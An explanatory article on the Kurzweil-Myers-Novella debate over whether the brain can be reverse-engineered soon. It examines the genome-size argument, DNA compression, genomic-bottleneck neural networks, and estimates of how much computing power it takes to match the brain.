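Novella gave Kurzweil credit for seeing that some technologies improve exponentially and surprise people who expect steady progress. He thought the Human Genome Project was a good example but a convenient one, because the last tenth of the genome was about as hard to read as the first. In other fields, he argued, each small improvement is much harder than the one before. He cited speech recognition, Kurzweil's own speciality, where gains in accuracy had slowed and people had adopted the technology more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. But within a few years, engineers were making rapid progress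 again with deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on data. This supports another of Novella's points, that nobody can predict the breakthroughs or obstacles in any single technology.

Novella disagreed mainly with Kurzweil's phrase about the brain "prior to" its interaction with the environment, replying that there is no such brain. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and depth perception from two eyes develops only if both eyes see. The motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language. These examples show that the genome does not build a working brain by itself, but not how much information the light, gravity and speech contribute, which is what Kurzweil's limit depends on.

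Novella accepted that the brain has repeated modules, but said that each one connects to other regions and to the body in its own way. He thought Kurzweil's picture was most accurate for the primary visual cortex, where neurons form an orderly map of what the eyes see. Researchers had made the most progress there because it was the easiest case. He said nobody knew how a pattern of connections could represent a word, with its sound, spelling and meaning, or even how hard it would be to find out.

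Novella had been willing to suggest dates in 2008, but now he would not guess. He also pointed out that understanding the brain's "basic" functions was such a vague goal that Kurzweil could claim at any point that scientists had reached it, and that someone could argue they already had.

### How the predictions turned out

In his first post, Myers had himself predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to put an unknown protein's sequence into a computer and get a complete description of its functions, and that experimenters would not have produced a full quantitative account of every protein involved in the brain's development and working. He was right on both counts, although the achievements he ruled out were so demanding that he was never likely to be wrong. He also correctly predicted that the media would not lose interest in Kurzweil.

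Protein structure prediction advanced much faster. In 2020, the AI company DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in a contest to predict protein shapes that experimenters had worked out but not yet published. The results came out in November, and about two thirds of its predictions were roughly as accurate as the experiments. DeepMind had trained the program on the sequences and structures of known proteins, without first working out how a chain folds step by step. By 2022 the company had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 AlphaFold 3 extended the method to proteins bound to DNA and many other molecules.

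So the step that Myers had called essential was largely complete by the end of 2020, the year in Gizmodo's headline. Myers also overstated his case when he claimed that nobody could calculate a protein's interactions even in principle. In 2021, researchers used AlphaFold and a similar program to screen millions of pairs of yeast proteins for those likely to interact.

But a protein's shape is only part of what Myers wanted to know. Many proteins have long stretches with no fixed shape, and biologists cannot learn from even a perfect structure when a cell makes the protein or what happens to the brain without it. Crystallographers had published the structures of both of Myers's examples, FABP7 in 2000 and RHEB in 2005, before he wrote his post, but biologists still needed experiments on living cells and animals to learn what the two proteins did. AlphaFold removed one of the obstacles Myers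 listed to deriving a brain from the genome, but Kurzweil had never planned to derive one that way.

Kurzweil's two-decade forecast runs until 2030, and he has not moved the date back. In 2013 he told O'Keefe that he had "consistently said 2029" for a functioning artificial brain. In a column on the 2012 book, the science writer Matt Ridley reported Kurzweil's claim that reverse-engineering the brain was keeping pace with the shrinking of computer circuits.

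In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil wrote that the world had "kept on schedule" for the Singularity and cited language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini as evidence. He credited recent advances in AI to better algorithms, plentiful data and hardware cheap enough to run many-layered neural networks, which he described as at least roughly modelled on the mammalian brain. These advances are reasons to expect a capable machine by 2029, but they are not evidence that neuroscientists will understand the brain by 2030.

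Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor agreed on detailed rules for their bet on the Turing test, but Kurzweil's 2010 forecast about the brain's principles came with no comparable way to check it.

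## What the size of the genome says about the brain's complexity

The arithmetic behind the million lines of code went largely unexamined in the 2010 dispute. One step is badly wrong, though a better calculation happens to give a similar number. A small genome limits how much design a newborn brain can contain, but not how long scientists will need to work that design out.

### The argument step by step

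DNA stores information in four chemical letters, which come in pairs. One letter of a pair determines the other, so each pair has four possible values and holds two bits. Kurzweil's argument runs as follows:

1. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. At two bits each, that makes 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. (Kurzweil rounded this up to 800 million.)
2. Much of the genome repeats itself, so lossless compression, from which a computer can restore every letter, shrinks it to about 50 million bytes.
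3. About half of that describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
4. At 25 bytes a line, this equals a million lines of computer code.
5. The brain's innate design comes from the genome, so it cannot hold more information than the genome does.
6. The innate design is therefore no more complex than a million-line program, and engineers already manage programs of that size.

The first step is sound. Most cells carry two copies of the genome, but the copies are nearly identical, so the second adds little.

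### How far the genome compresses

Kurzweil's argument requires compressing the genome about sixteenfold, and no lossless compressor comes close. In *JARVIS3*, Sousa, Pinho and Pratas (2024) reduced the complete human genome from about 780 million bytes to about 539 million, a saving of less than a third. This was the best result in a public benchmark at the time. A language model trained on DNA used 1.47 bits per letter instead of two and ranked fourth in the same benchmark, according to *DNA Compression with Genomic Language Models*. In *Hecate*, Szewczyk and Rahmann (2026) reached 1.56 bits per character in the genome file with a program built for speed as well as size.

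The genome is repetitive, as Kurzweil believed, but the repeats are not exact. The most common repeat, a stretch of about 300 letters called Alu, occurs more than a million times. Mutations have changed most of the copies, and a lossless compressor has to record every change.

Far smaller files exist. In *Reference Based Genome Compression*, Chern, Ochoa and colleagues (2012) stored the genome of James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, in 6.99 million bytes. But they stored only its differences from a standard human genome, so restoring it also requires that standard genome. Their figure reflects how little two people's genomes differ and is almost no help in estimating how much information a human genome holds.

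Data that compresses poorly may still have a shorter description. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which one file looked completely random, and general-purpose programs could not shrink it. One group guessed that it came from a standard random-number routine, which computes a long series from a single starting number, or seed. Their program tried the seeds from 0 to 65,535, found the right one, and stored the whole file in 14 bytes. A short formula could in principle generate the human genome too, but many of the genome's letters record chance mutations that built up over millions of years and made no difference to the organism, and a short formula is unlikely to reproduce them.

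### The share that matters

If many letters in the genome make no difference, Kurzweil could have left them out instead of compressing them. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, and nobody thinks its brain is 40 times as complex. *Lost in translation*, an article on how much brains differ from person to person, calls it implausible that every position in the human genome has a function.

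Biologists can estimate how much of the genome matters by comparing species. Natural selection tends to remove harmful changes, so the sequences where changes would do harm stay similar over millions of years. Comparisons among mammals suggest that selection preserves roughly 5 to 11 percent of human DNA, or 38 to 83 million bytes. Only about 2 percent of the genome codes for proteins, according to *GeneZip*. Much of the other preserved DNA helps control when and where cells make proteins.

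| Way of measuring the genome | Millions of bytes | Half of it, at 25 bytes a line |
|---|---|---|
| Every letter at two bits | 750 | 15 million lines |
| Lossless compression, 2024 | 539 | 11 million lines |
| DNA that selection preserves | 38 to 83 | 0.8 to 1.7 million lines |
| Kurzweil's figure | 50 | 1 million lines |
| DNA that codes for proteins | 15 | 0.3 million lines |

Kurzweil's 50 million bytes is therefore a reasonable estimate, though not for the reason he gave. Nobody could restore a person's exact genome from the preserved part alone, but he was only trying to estimate how much information the design contains. The estimate could be too low, because comparisons between species miss DNA that became useful only recently in human evolution. It could also be too high, because many positions in preserved DNA can hold more than one letter without harm.

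### Half for the brain

The halving is harder to defend. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, point out that most traits depend on many genetic variants and that most variants affect several traits. RHEB, one of the two proteins Myers picked, works in cells throughout the body, and there is no sensible way to divide the gene for such a protein between the brain and other organs.

If Kurzweil's "half" means the share of genes active in the brain, it is too low, since most human genes are active there. It could also mean the extra information needed to specify a brain once the rest of the body is specified, but nobody has measured that. Kurzweil doesn't need this step anyway, because counting the whole genome towards the brain would only double his limit.

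### What a description length limits

Myers and Novella mainly attacked the fifth step, the claim that the genome limits the brain's innate design. The relevant measure is description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given object. A very short program can produce a row of a million ones, but a program that produces a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs about a million bits, because it can't do much better than list the results.

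Suppose that some process builds an object from instructions. A program that contains the instructions and simulates the process will then produce the object too. The object's shortest description cannot be longer than that program, which gives a limit for the brain:

**innate design ≤ genome + the cell that reads it + the environment in which it develops**

Kurzweil counted only the genome. A fertilised egg also supplies proteins, membranes and chemical marks that control which parts of the DNA can be read. Mitchell and Cheney note that the parents' DNA directed how these were made, so the genome probably already contains much of this information. The simulation would also have to include the physics of how proteins fold and cell surfaces stick. These laws can be written down briefly, even if computing their effects takes a very long time.

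The environment is a more serious omission. Novella rightly argued in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* that light, movement and speech should be counted. But children who grow up in very different surroundings develop much the same visual areas, which suggests that the brain's design depends only on general features of what the eyes receive, such as edges and matching images from both eyes. Those features probably take few bits to describe. The vocabulary of a particular language takes many more, but it is part of what a person learns rather than part of the design.

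Chance also affects how a brain develops. Animals with identical genes grow somewhat different brains even in identical conditions. An exact description of one newborn's brain would have to record all these accidents, but a description of the design could leave them out, because any of countless outcomes would make a normal brain. This partly answers Myers's point that no two pyramidal neurons are alike, since a short program can include an instruction to vary the branches at random within certain limits.

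The limit still holds when these additions are included. Nobody has measured their size, so 25 million bytes is not a firm limit, but neither Myers nor Novella gave a reason to think the additions would raise it to anything like a quadrillion lines.

### What the limit leaves out

A short program can take a very long time to run. In 1988 the IBM physicist Charles Bennett gave the name logical depth to, roughly, the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description, or from one nearly as short. A record of coin tosses has a long description but little depth, because the program only has to print it. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory gives an example of the opposite, a one-line instruction to find the network that best plays the board game Go, given its rules. Carrying out that instruction takes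 an enormous amount of computing.

The brain is probably deep in this sense, since building one takes billions of cells interacting for many months. Myers's complaint about protein folding was really about depth. It is a strong objection to simulating a brain's growth from its DNA, but Kurzweil never planned to do that.

The difficulty of finding a short program is a bigger problem for him. In the compression contest, the winning trick needed only 65,536 attempts because the group had guessed which routine produced the file. Ribeiro and colleagues had held back a second file of the same kind, made from a different seed, and the trick failed on it. Each extra bit in an unknown program doubles the number of candidates, so nobody could find a program of 25 million bytes by trying them all. Scientists can do much better by experiment, but they can't tell from the program's length how many experiments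 they will need. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can find the shortest description of every object. According to Zador, evolution needed hundreds of millions of years and countless quadrillions of animals to arrive at the wiring rules in today's genomes.

The limit also leaves out everything a person learns after birth, as Kurzweil himself accepted.

### Myers's seed and the Intel chip

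Myers thought it was a mistake to treat the size of the genome as a limit on the brain's complexity. He compared the genome to a seed of information that starts a process, and argued that later interactions "add progressively more information".

Myers was right that information from outside, such as speech, lengthens the description. But he was also thinking of the signals that cells in an embryo send one another, which do not lengthen it, because the cells are carrying out instructions that the program already contains. Here he confused the length of a description with the difficulty of working out its consequences. The result may be extremely intricate and impossible for any biologist to predict, but the same program still produces it, just as one short formula produces every detail of the Mandelbrot set.

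Myers's comparison with an Intel processor relies on information from outside the chip. Programmers write a computer's software separately, so the number of transistors doesn't limit it. Myers added that a perfect emulator of the chip would not include the video game Halo. The comparison suits an adult brain, whose innate design does not include French or a surgeon's skills, but it does not refute a limit on the innate design alone.

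The comparison is a stronger objection to Kurzweil's forecast than to the calculation behind it. To match an adult by 2029, a machine would need an adult's knowledge or a way to acquire it. If its makers want to copy the brain's way of acquiring knowledge, they have to find out how the brain learns, which they cannot infer from the size of the genome.

### Why the genome cannot list the connections

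Zador's paper also includes a calculation that shows how little of the brain's wiring the genome can specify directly. To identify one cell among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, because 2³⁶ is roughly 69 billion. A list of the targets of 10¹⁴ synapses would therefore need

10¹⁴ × 36 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits,

while the whole genome holds 6 × 10⁹. The list is about 600,000 times too long. Zador describes the gap as at least six orders of magnitude, or a millionfold, which slightly overstates what his own figures give.

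The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Many neurons connect mostly to others nearby. If every target were among the nearest 100,000 cells, each address would take only 17 bits, but the list would still be about 280,000 times too long for the genome. *Lost in translation* quotes a common estimate of one bit per synapse, and even that would require about 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

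For a very small nervous system, by contrast, the genome is large enough to list every connection. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table with one bit for every possible pair would take about 90,000 bits. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) compare this with the worm's genome, which is about 200 million bits, or some 2,000 times the size of the table.

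Most of the wiring in a human brain must come from compact rules, from learning or from chance. A very short rule can produce a grid of any size, as in Zador's example of a network in which every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. Real neurons also carry surface molecules that growing axons use to find their targets, so the genome can specify which kinds of cell should connect without listing the individual cells.

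*Lost in translation* concludes from the gap that much of the brain's functional architecture must vary from person to person. But this follows only for details that no shared rule produces. Two people with the grid rule would have identical grids, no matter how many connections the grids contained.

The calculation supports part of each side's argument. The genome is small enough that the rules for wiring the brain must be compact, and Kurzweil's repeated module is one way to make them so. But Myers was right that the number of base pairs doesn't limit the information in an adult's wiring, which could be hundreds of thousands of times more than the genome contains.

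The calculation doesn't show how much of the wiring comes from rules and how much from learning. Zador thinks rules account for a great deal, because many animals can do so much so early in life. A colt walks within hours of birth. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs its own species' burrow. Rules and learning often work together. When young rats first explore outside the nest, certain neurons immediately begin to fire at particular places, but the place where each neuron fires depends on where the rat has been.

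### Networks built from a small genome

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and wiring the "genomic bottleneck". He thinks it may be useful, because compact rules are more likely to work in new situations. Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether a small set of rules could give an artificial neural network an ability before it had any training of its own.

The researchers gave every artificial neuron a label made of ones and zeros, loosely modelled on the molecules that mark real cells. A small "genomic" network took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair produced a much larger network. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, then used the small one to rebuild the large one. They repeated this cycle 500 times for the simplest task. Finally,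 they tested the rebuilt network without further training.

| Task | Compression | Score without further training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the connections of a rebuilt digit-recognition network, its score fell to 10 percent, the same as guessing, so its ability depended on how the rules arranged the connections. They also compressed a network that played the video game BeamRider about 3,500-fold, and it kept nearly all its skill.

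The evidence that compact rules help in new situations is mixed. A network that started from the rules for digits learned pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections. The rules for photographs did help with pictures of house numbers, and worked as well as copying all the original connections while taking up 92 times less space. On the photographs themselves, a compressed network started with a higher score than an ordinary one but then learned no faster.

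These experiments show that a few thousand numbers can encode a useful ability in hundreds of thousands of connections. The gap between the genome's size and the brain's complexity is still hundreds of times wider than the largest compression in the experiments. Shuvaev and colleagues also acknowledge that their method is unrealistic as a model of evolution, because it writes what each network has learned back into its genome. One variant described in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) comes closer to real development by storing a range of likely strengths for each connection instead of a fixed value. The experiments are also of limited use to Kurzweil because the researchers found the compact rules by training the large and small networks together, not by recovering them from a finished network of unknown design, as reverse-engineering the brain would require.

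*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the method to networks whose signals loop back on themselves. Again, the networks built from compact rules did as well as networks trained directly. But among those trained directly, the connections within each module were harder to compress in networks that had learned the easier of two tasks. The amount of information in a network may therefore be a poor guide to the difficulty of its task.

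### Program, data or generative model

Kurzweil treated the genome as a program by counting lines of code. Myers objected in his first post that the genome is only the data, and that the program is the development of the organism. This distinction doesn't change the limit on the brain's complexity. A computer can run a string of bits as a program or feed them to another program, but either way the total has to include both the genome and whatever reads it. The distinction does matter for understanding the design, because a programmer can often follow well-written code but can rarely make sense of a table of numbers.

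Mitchell and Cheney think it is misleading to call the genome a program, because that suggests explicit instructions that cells carry out in order. Biologists have used the comparison since 1961, when Ernst Mayr introduced it and François Jacob and Jacques Monod did so independently. Mitchell and Cheney also reject the popular comparison with a blueprint, since the parts of the genome do not correspond to parts of the body. They compare the genome instead to the middle layer of an autoencoder, a neural network in which an encoder compresses a picture into a layer with very few units and a decoder expands the result into a picture again. An autoencoder trained on pictures of horses, for example, can generate pictures of new horses. In their comparison, evolution is the encoder and the cells of the embryo are the decoder. Unlike an autoencoder, an embryo has to build its own decoder as it grows,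 with each new type of cell reading the DNA in a new way.

This "generative model" explains why a single gene affects many traits and why embryos tolerate so much genetic variation. If it is right, Kurzweil's million lines would look more like the connection strengths of a trained network than like software, and no section of them would describe the visual cortex. The comparison is still loose, however, because Mitchell and Cheney leave open which physical parts of the genome correspond to the numbers in the narrow layer.

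### What the limit implies for a date

Kurzweil was right that the brain's innate design does not need trillions of lines of code. His error about compression hardly matters, because even the whole uncompressed genome amounts to only 30 million lines.

He had much less reason to infer that the work would be quick. Programmers on large projects write perhaps ten finished lines of code a day, by a common rule of thumb. Five hundred of them could therefore write a million lines in 200 working days, if they knew what to write. Scientists would have to spend nearly all the time before 2029 finding that out, and the limit doesn't show how quickly they will do so. The limit is somewhat encouraging, because they could explain the innate design without explaining each of 10¹⁴ connections. But they would still have to discover which features of the wiring belong to the design and which came from experience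 or accident.

The genome of the worm *C. elegans* takes up 25 million bytes uncompressed, the same size Kurzweil gives for the design of the human brain. Biologists published a map of the worm's neural wiring in 1986 and nearly all of its genome in 1998. More than 25 years later, neuroscientists were still trying to explain how its 302 neurons produce its behaviour.

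## Counting neurons when each neuron is itself complex

Kurzweil's case for an early date also relied on an estimate of how fast a computer must be to match the brain. The usual calculation counts one simple operation for each signal that reaches a synapse. Many neuroscientists object that a neuron does far more with its signals than add them up, and since 2003 several groups have tried to measure how much more.

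### How the calculation works

The calculation multiplies four numbers:

**neurons × synapses per neuron × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal**

With 10¹¹ neurons, 1,000 synapses on each, one signal a second at each synapse and one operation per signal, the result is

10¹¹ × 10³ × 1 × 1 = 10¹⁴ operations per second.

When a signal arrives, the computer's one operation is to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, and the neuron fires if its voltage has passed the threshold. Modellers call this kind of neuron a point neuron because it has a single voltage and no branches. IBM's group built its 2009 cortex simulation from point neurons.

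In 1999 Kurzweil used the same numbers of neurons and synapses but assumed 200 signals a second instead of one, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶. That rate is much too high. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) cites an estimate, based on the brain's energy supply, that the average neuron in the cortex fires about once every six seconds. Even 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. If the six-second estimate is right, Kurzweil's rate was more than a thousand times too high, so his total happens to leave room for about a thousand operations per signal.

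Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to do everything a human brain does, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. He was estimating an amount that would suffice rather than the minimum, so a better design might need less.

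Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate on the retina instead of counting synapses. The retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement at a million points about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he predicted that cheap machines would have this power in the 2020s. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by size, and got 10¹³. Kurzweil used a similar method in his 2012 book. He assumed 3,000 calculations for each cycle of a pattern recognizer, 100 cycles a second and 300 million recognizers, or about 10¹⁴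 calculations a second.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Other estimates are far higher. In 2005 Kurzweil himself gave an upper figure of 10¹⁹ for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a personality, allowing 1,000 calculations per signal for interactions within the dendrites. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers (2015), who disputed Kurzweil's hardware date, included computations in dendrites and other parts of the cell and arrived at 10²¹. Markram has estimated 4 × 10²⁹ for a simulation of the brain's molecules. In a 2008 study of whole-brain emulation, the Oxford philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom listed requirements from 10¹⁵ for a model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for the random behaviour of single molecules.

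| Estimate | What it counts | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | The retina's work, scaled up by size | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, 2012 | Pattern recognizers | 10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Signals at synapses, 1 to 100 operations each | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Signals at synapses, one operation each | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2005, upper figure | Signals at synapses, 1,000 operations each | 10¹⁹ |
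| Dettmers, 2015 | Computations in dendrites and elsewhere in the cell | 10²¹ |
| Markram, 2018 | Molecules | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, highest | Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

Most estimates that count signals at synapses lie between 10¹² and 10¹⁷, and they differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates used. The much larger gaps between estimates depend on the smallest part the model has to include. Nobody can settle what that part is by counting, because the answer depends on which parts affect what the brain does.

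The highest figures measure how hard it is to simulate molecules on a digital computer, not how much computing the brain does. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Sandberg calculated that 20 watts could power at most 1.6 × 10²² erasures a second at body temperature. Carlsmith considered it unlikely that a machine would need to exceed this limit to match the brain, though he did not regard the argument as conclusive.

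### What the branches do

Counting one addition per signal means treating the neuron as a switch that closes when enough current reaches it. In this older view, dendrites were passive cables that carried signals to the cell body and weakened them on the way. But dendrites contain channels that open at particular voltages. According to *Local processors*, a review of dendrites and artificial intelligence, signals with the right timing and position can set off a local dendritic spike larger than the sum of its inputs. Eric Jonas, who tested the methods of neuroscience on a computer chip, told Carlsmith that such activity could conceivably require between ten and 100,000 times as much computing as simple addition.

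Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, tested how badly simple addition fails. They simulated a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, using a compartmental model, which divides the neuron into many connected electrical segments that follow the real cell's shape. They activated dozens of synapses in varied arrangements and tried to predict how fast the cell would fire.

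A formula that added all the inputs together explained 82 percent of the variation, and a formula with two layers explained 94 percent. In the first layer, each of several dozen thin branches added up its own inputs and passed the total through an S-shaped curve, so the branch responded weakly to a few inputs and strongly to more, then levelled off. In the second layer, the cell body added up the results from the branches. In 2004, experimenters stimulated thin dendrites of living rat neurons and found a similar pattern. Nearby inputs on one branch combined along an S-shaped curve, while inputs to different branches simply added up.

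A second layer need not add much computation. In Carlsmith's example, a point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 additions, plus about ten operations to decide whether to fire. If the neuron has ten branches that each make a decision, the total rises only from 1,010 operations to 1,120. The increase is much larger if a simulation has to recalculate every branch each millisecond, because most synapses receive a signal only about once a second. A hundred branches per neuron could then increase the computation a hundredfold.

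### Human dendrites and exclusive-or

Scientists can study living human neurons when surgeons remove brain tissue to treat epilepsy or a tumour. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded from the dendrites and cell bodies of neurons in slices of such tissue. Fişek and Häusser (2020) write in *Are Human Dendrites Different?* that this study and one by another group were the first to record directly from the dendrites of human neocortical neurons.

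Gidon's group found a kind of dendritic spike, carried by calcium, that nobody had described before. It was largest when the input just reached the threshold and shrank as the input grew stronger. A branch with such spikes can compute exclusive-or (XOR), which means it responds to either of two inputs alone but not to both together.

A simple switch cannot compute XOR, which requires firing when exactly one of two inputs is active. The switch multiplies each input by a strength, adds the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. It must not fire when there is no input, so the threshold cannot be below zero. Each weighted input must exceed the threshold on its own, so the two together exceed it by even more, and the switch wrongly fires when both are active. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* notes that the earliest artificial neural networks failed at XOR for this reason,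 and that their designers had to add another layer to solve it.

Gidon's group observed the spikes in real tissue but demonstrated the XOR calculation in a computer model, as *Active Dendrites and Local Field Potentials* explains. Nobody has shown that a working brain uses it. A later simulation study, *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, compared a model dendrite with and without calcium channels. The voltage in the dendrite without channels rose steadily with the number of active synapses until it reached a ceiling. Adding the channels stopped this steady rise, as XOR requires. The computation also depended on the timing of the signals, so a branch with the right channels will not compute XOR under all conditions.

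Rats seem to lack this mechanism. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares human and rat neurons from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, and reports that only the human cells have the current that makes XOR possible in a single branch. Modellers who base their estimates on rodent neurons may therefore underestimate the complexity of human ones, though this one difference isn't enough to tell by how much.

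### A deep network to imitate one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure a neuron's complexity by the size of the artificial neural network that can imitate it. They first tested a point neuron with 100 synapses, and a network with a single unit between input and output predicted its spikes almost perfectly. They then used a compartmental model of a large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They sent random signals to synapses all over its branches and trained networks to predict whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

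Their ordinary networks all failed, even after a thorough search through different sizes. A network designed for signals that unfold over time succeeded with seven layers of 128 units each. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it did not, the network gave the first a higher probability of containing a spike 99.1 percent of the time. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) describes this as 99 percent accuracy, but ordinary accuracy would mean little here because neurons are silent most of the time. If a neuron fires once a second, a program that never predicted a spike would be right for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, or 99.9 percent of the time.

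The researchers next removed NMDA receptors from the simulated cell. These receptors pass more current when the voltage around them is already high, so a signal's effect depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. Their current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, which lets signals that arrive at different times combine. Without these receptors, an ordinary network with one layer of 128 units predicted the cell's spikes as well as the seven-layer network had predicted those of the full cell. NMDA receptors on the dendrites thus accounted for most of the extra depth.

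*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the version published in the journal Neuron, gives a range of five to eight layers. Beniaguev told Quanta Magazine that he had expected three or four. Konrad Kording, who did the chip study with Jonas, thought the result made dendrites and individual neurons much more important to study.

Carlsmith calculated how much computation such networks would need for a whole brain. The seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, to simulate one millisecond of one neuron's activity. That is 2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for each neuron. A brain of 10¹¹ neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ operations a second, 100,000 times Kurzweil's 1999 figure.

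| Model of each neuron | Operations per second for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit, updated every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Point neuron with two equations | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations, without branches | 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer network | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Compartmental model that the network imitates | about 10²⁴ (very rough) |

The total for the seven-layer network is probably too high, because most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum and the great majority of those are tiny cells with few synapses. If such a network were needed only for each of the cortex's 22 billion neurons, the total would be about 4 × 10²⁰.

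A neuron that takes a network of roughly 1,000 units to imitate is not necessarily 1,000 times as complex as one unit. London told Quanta Magazine that the relationship between the number of layers and complexity "is not obvious". Beniaguev and colleagues also regard their result as an upper limit, since their training might have missed a much smaller network. The result could also understate the neuron's complexity. Grace Lindsay pointed out that they had compared one model with another, and a real neuron may do things that the compartmental model leaves out. Nobody can yet record all of a living neuron's inputs along with all its outputs.

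A thing can also be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. Carlsmith notes that forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but the hurricane could not perform the supercomputer's other tasks. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed an experiment that would help show whether a neuron is a powerful computer or only hard to predict. A seven-layer network can learn to recognise handwritten digits, so researchers could try to find synaptic strengths that let a single neuron do the same. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who advised Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that a single neuron could. If it could, that would be strong evidence against simple models of neurons.

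### Synapses, chemical messengers and glia

Synapses also vary in strength rather than being simply on or off. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated how many distinct strengths a synapse can have in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. Their co-authors included Terry Sejnowski, who had defended Kurzweil's forecast. They reconstructed a piece of rat hippocampus from electron microscope images and looked for axons that made two or more synapses on the same dendrite. Such synapses have received the same signals and sit on the same cell, so any difference in their size should reflect chance. The smaller these differences, the more distinct sizes a synapse can reliably have. They concluded that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable strengths.

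This result hardly affects the estimates. A single byte can hold 4.7 bits, and Modha's estimate for IBM already allowed about fifteen bytes per synapse. It also adds no operations, because a computer adds a number with 26 possible values as easily as a number with two. The rules by which synapses change as an animal learns are a greater source of uncertainty. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 operations per signal for them, but neuroscientists do not agree on the rules.

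Some signals bypass synapses. Neurons release more than a hundred kinds of neuropeptide, small proteins that drift through the fluid between cells and change how whole groups of neurons respond. In the worm *C. elegans*, they carry signals between neurons that no synapse connects. Carlsmith quotes two physiologists who call peptides "public announcements" and estimate that a nerve ending may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet. Slow signals that reach many cells need few updates, so they add little to the number of operations.

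Glia, the brain's other cells, also take part in some behaviour. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes track failed attempts to swim and eventually make the fish give up. Better counts put the ratio of glia to neurons at about one to one, rather than the ten to one that textbooks used to give. By one estimate, a glial cell uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. If simulating a glial cell took as much computation as simulating a neuron, including glia would roughly double the total computation.

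Carlsmith was less sure about electrical synapses, which pass current directly from one cell to another. They are much rarer than chemical synapses, but a computer might have to update them every millisecond instead of about once a second. In that case, they would have to be at least 1,000 times rarer to add little computation. He set them aside largely because neuroscientists treat them as secondary, and he acknowledged that this view might reflect the limits of their instruments.

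Signals outside the synapses are a bigger problem for understanding the brain than for calculating its speed. A list of neurons and synapses does not show where a peptide goes or which cells respond to it, so scientists have to find that out by experiment.

### Whether the detail matters

In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues found a smaller model, as Beniaguev and colleagues had expected. It imitates the same simulated neuron with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, where the seven-layer network used millions. The model keeps a set of internal memories that fade at different speeds, so it does not need many layers to represent the lasting effect of earlier signals. If a computer uses each of the 10,000 numbers once per millisecond, in one multiplication and one addition, then 10¹¹ such neurons need about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. That is a thousandth of what the seven-layer network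 would need. It is a hundred times Kurzweil's 1999 figure but below the upper figure he gave in 2005.

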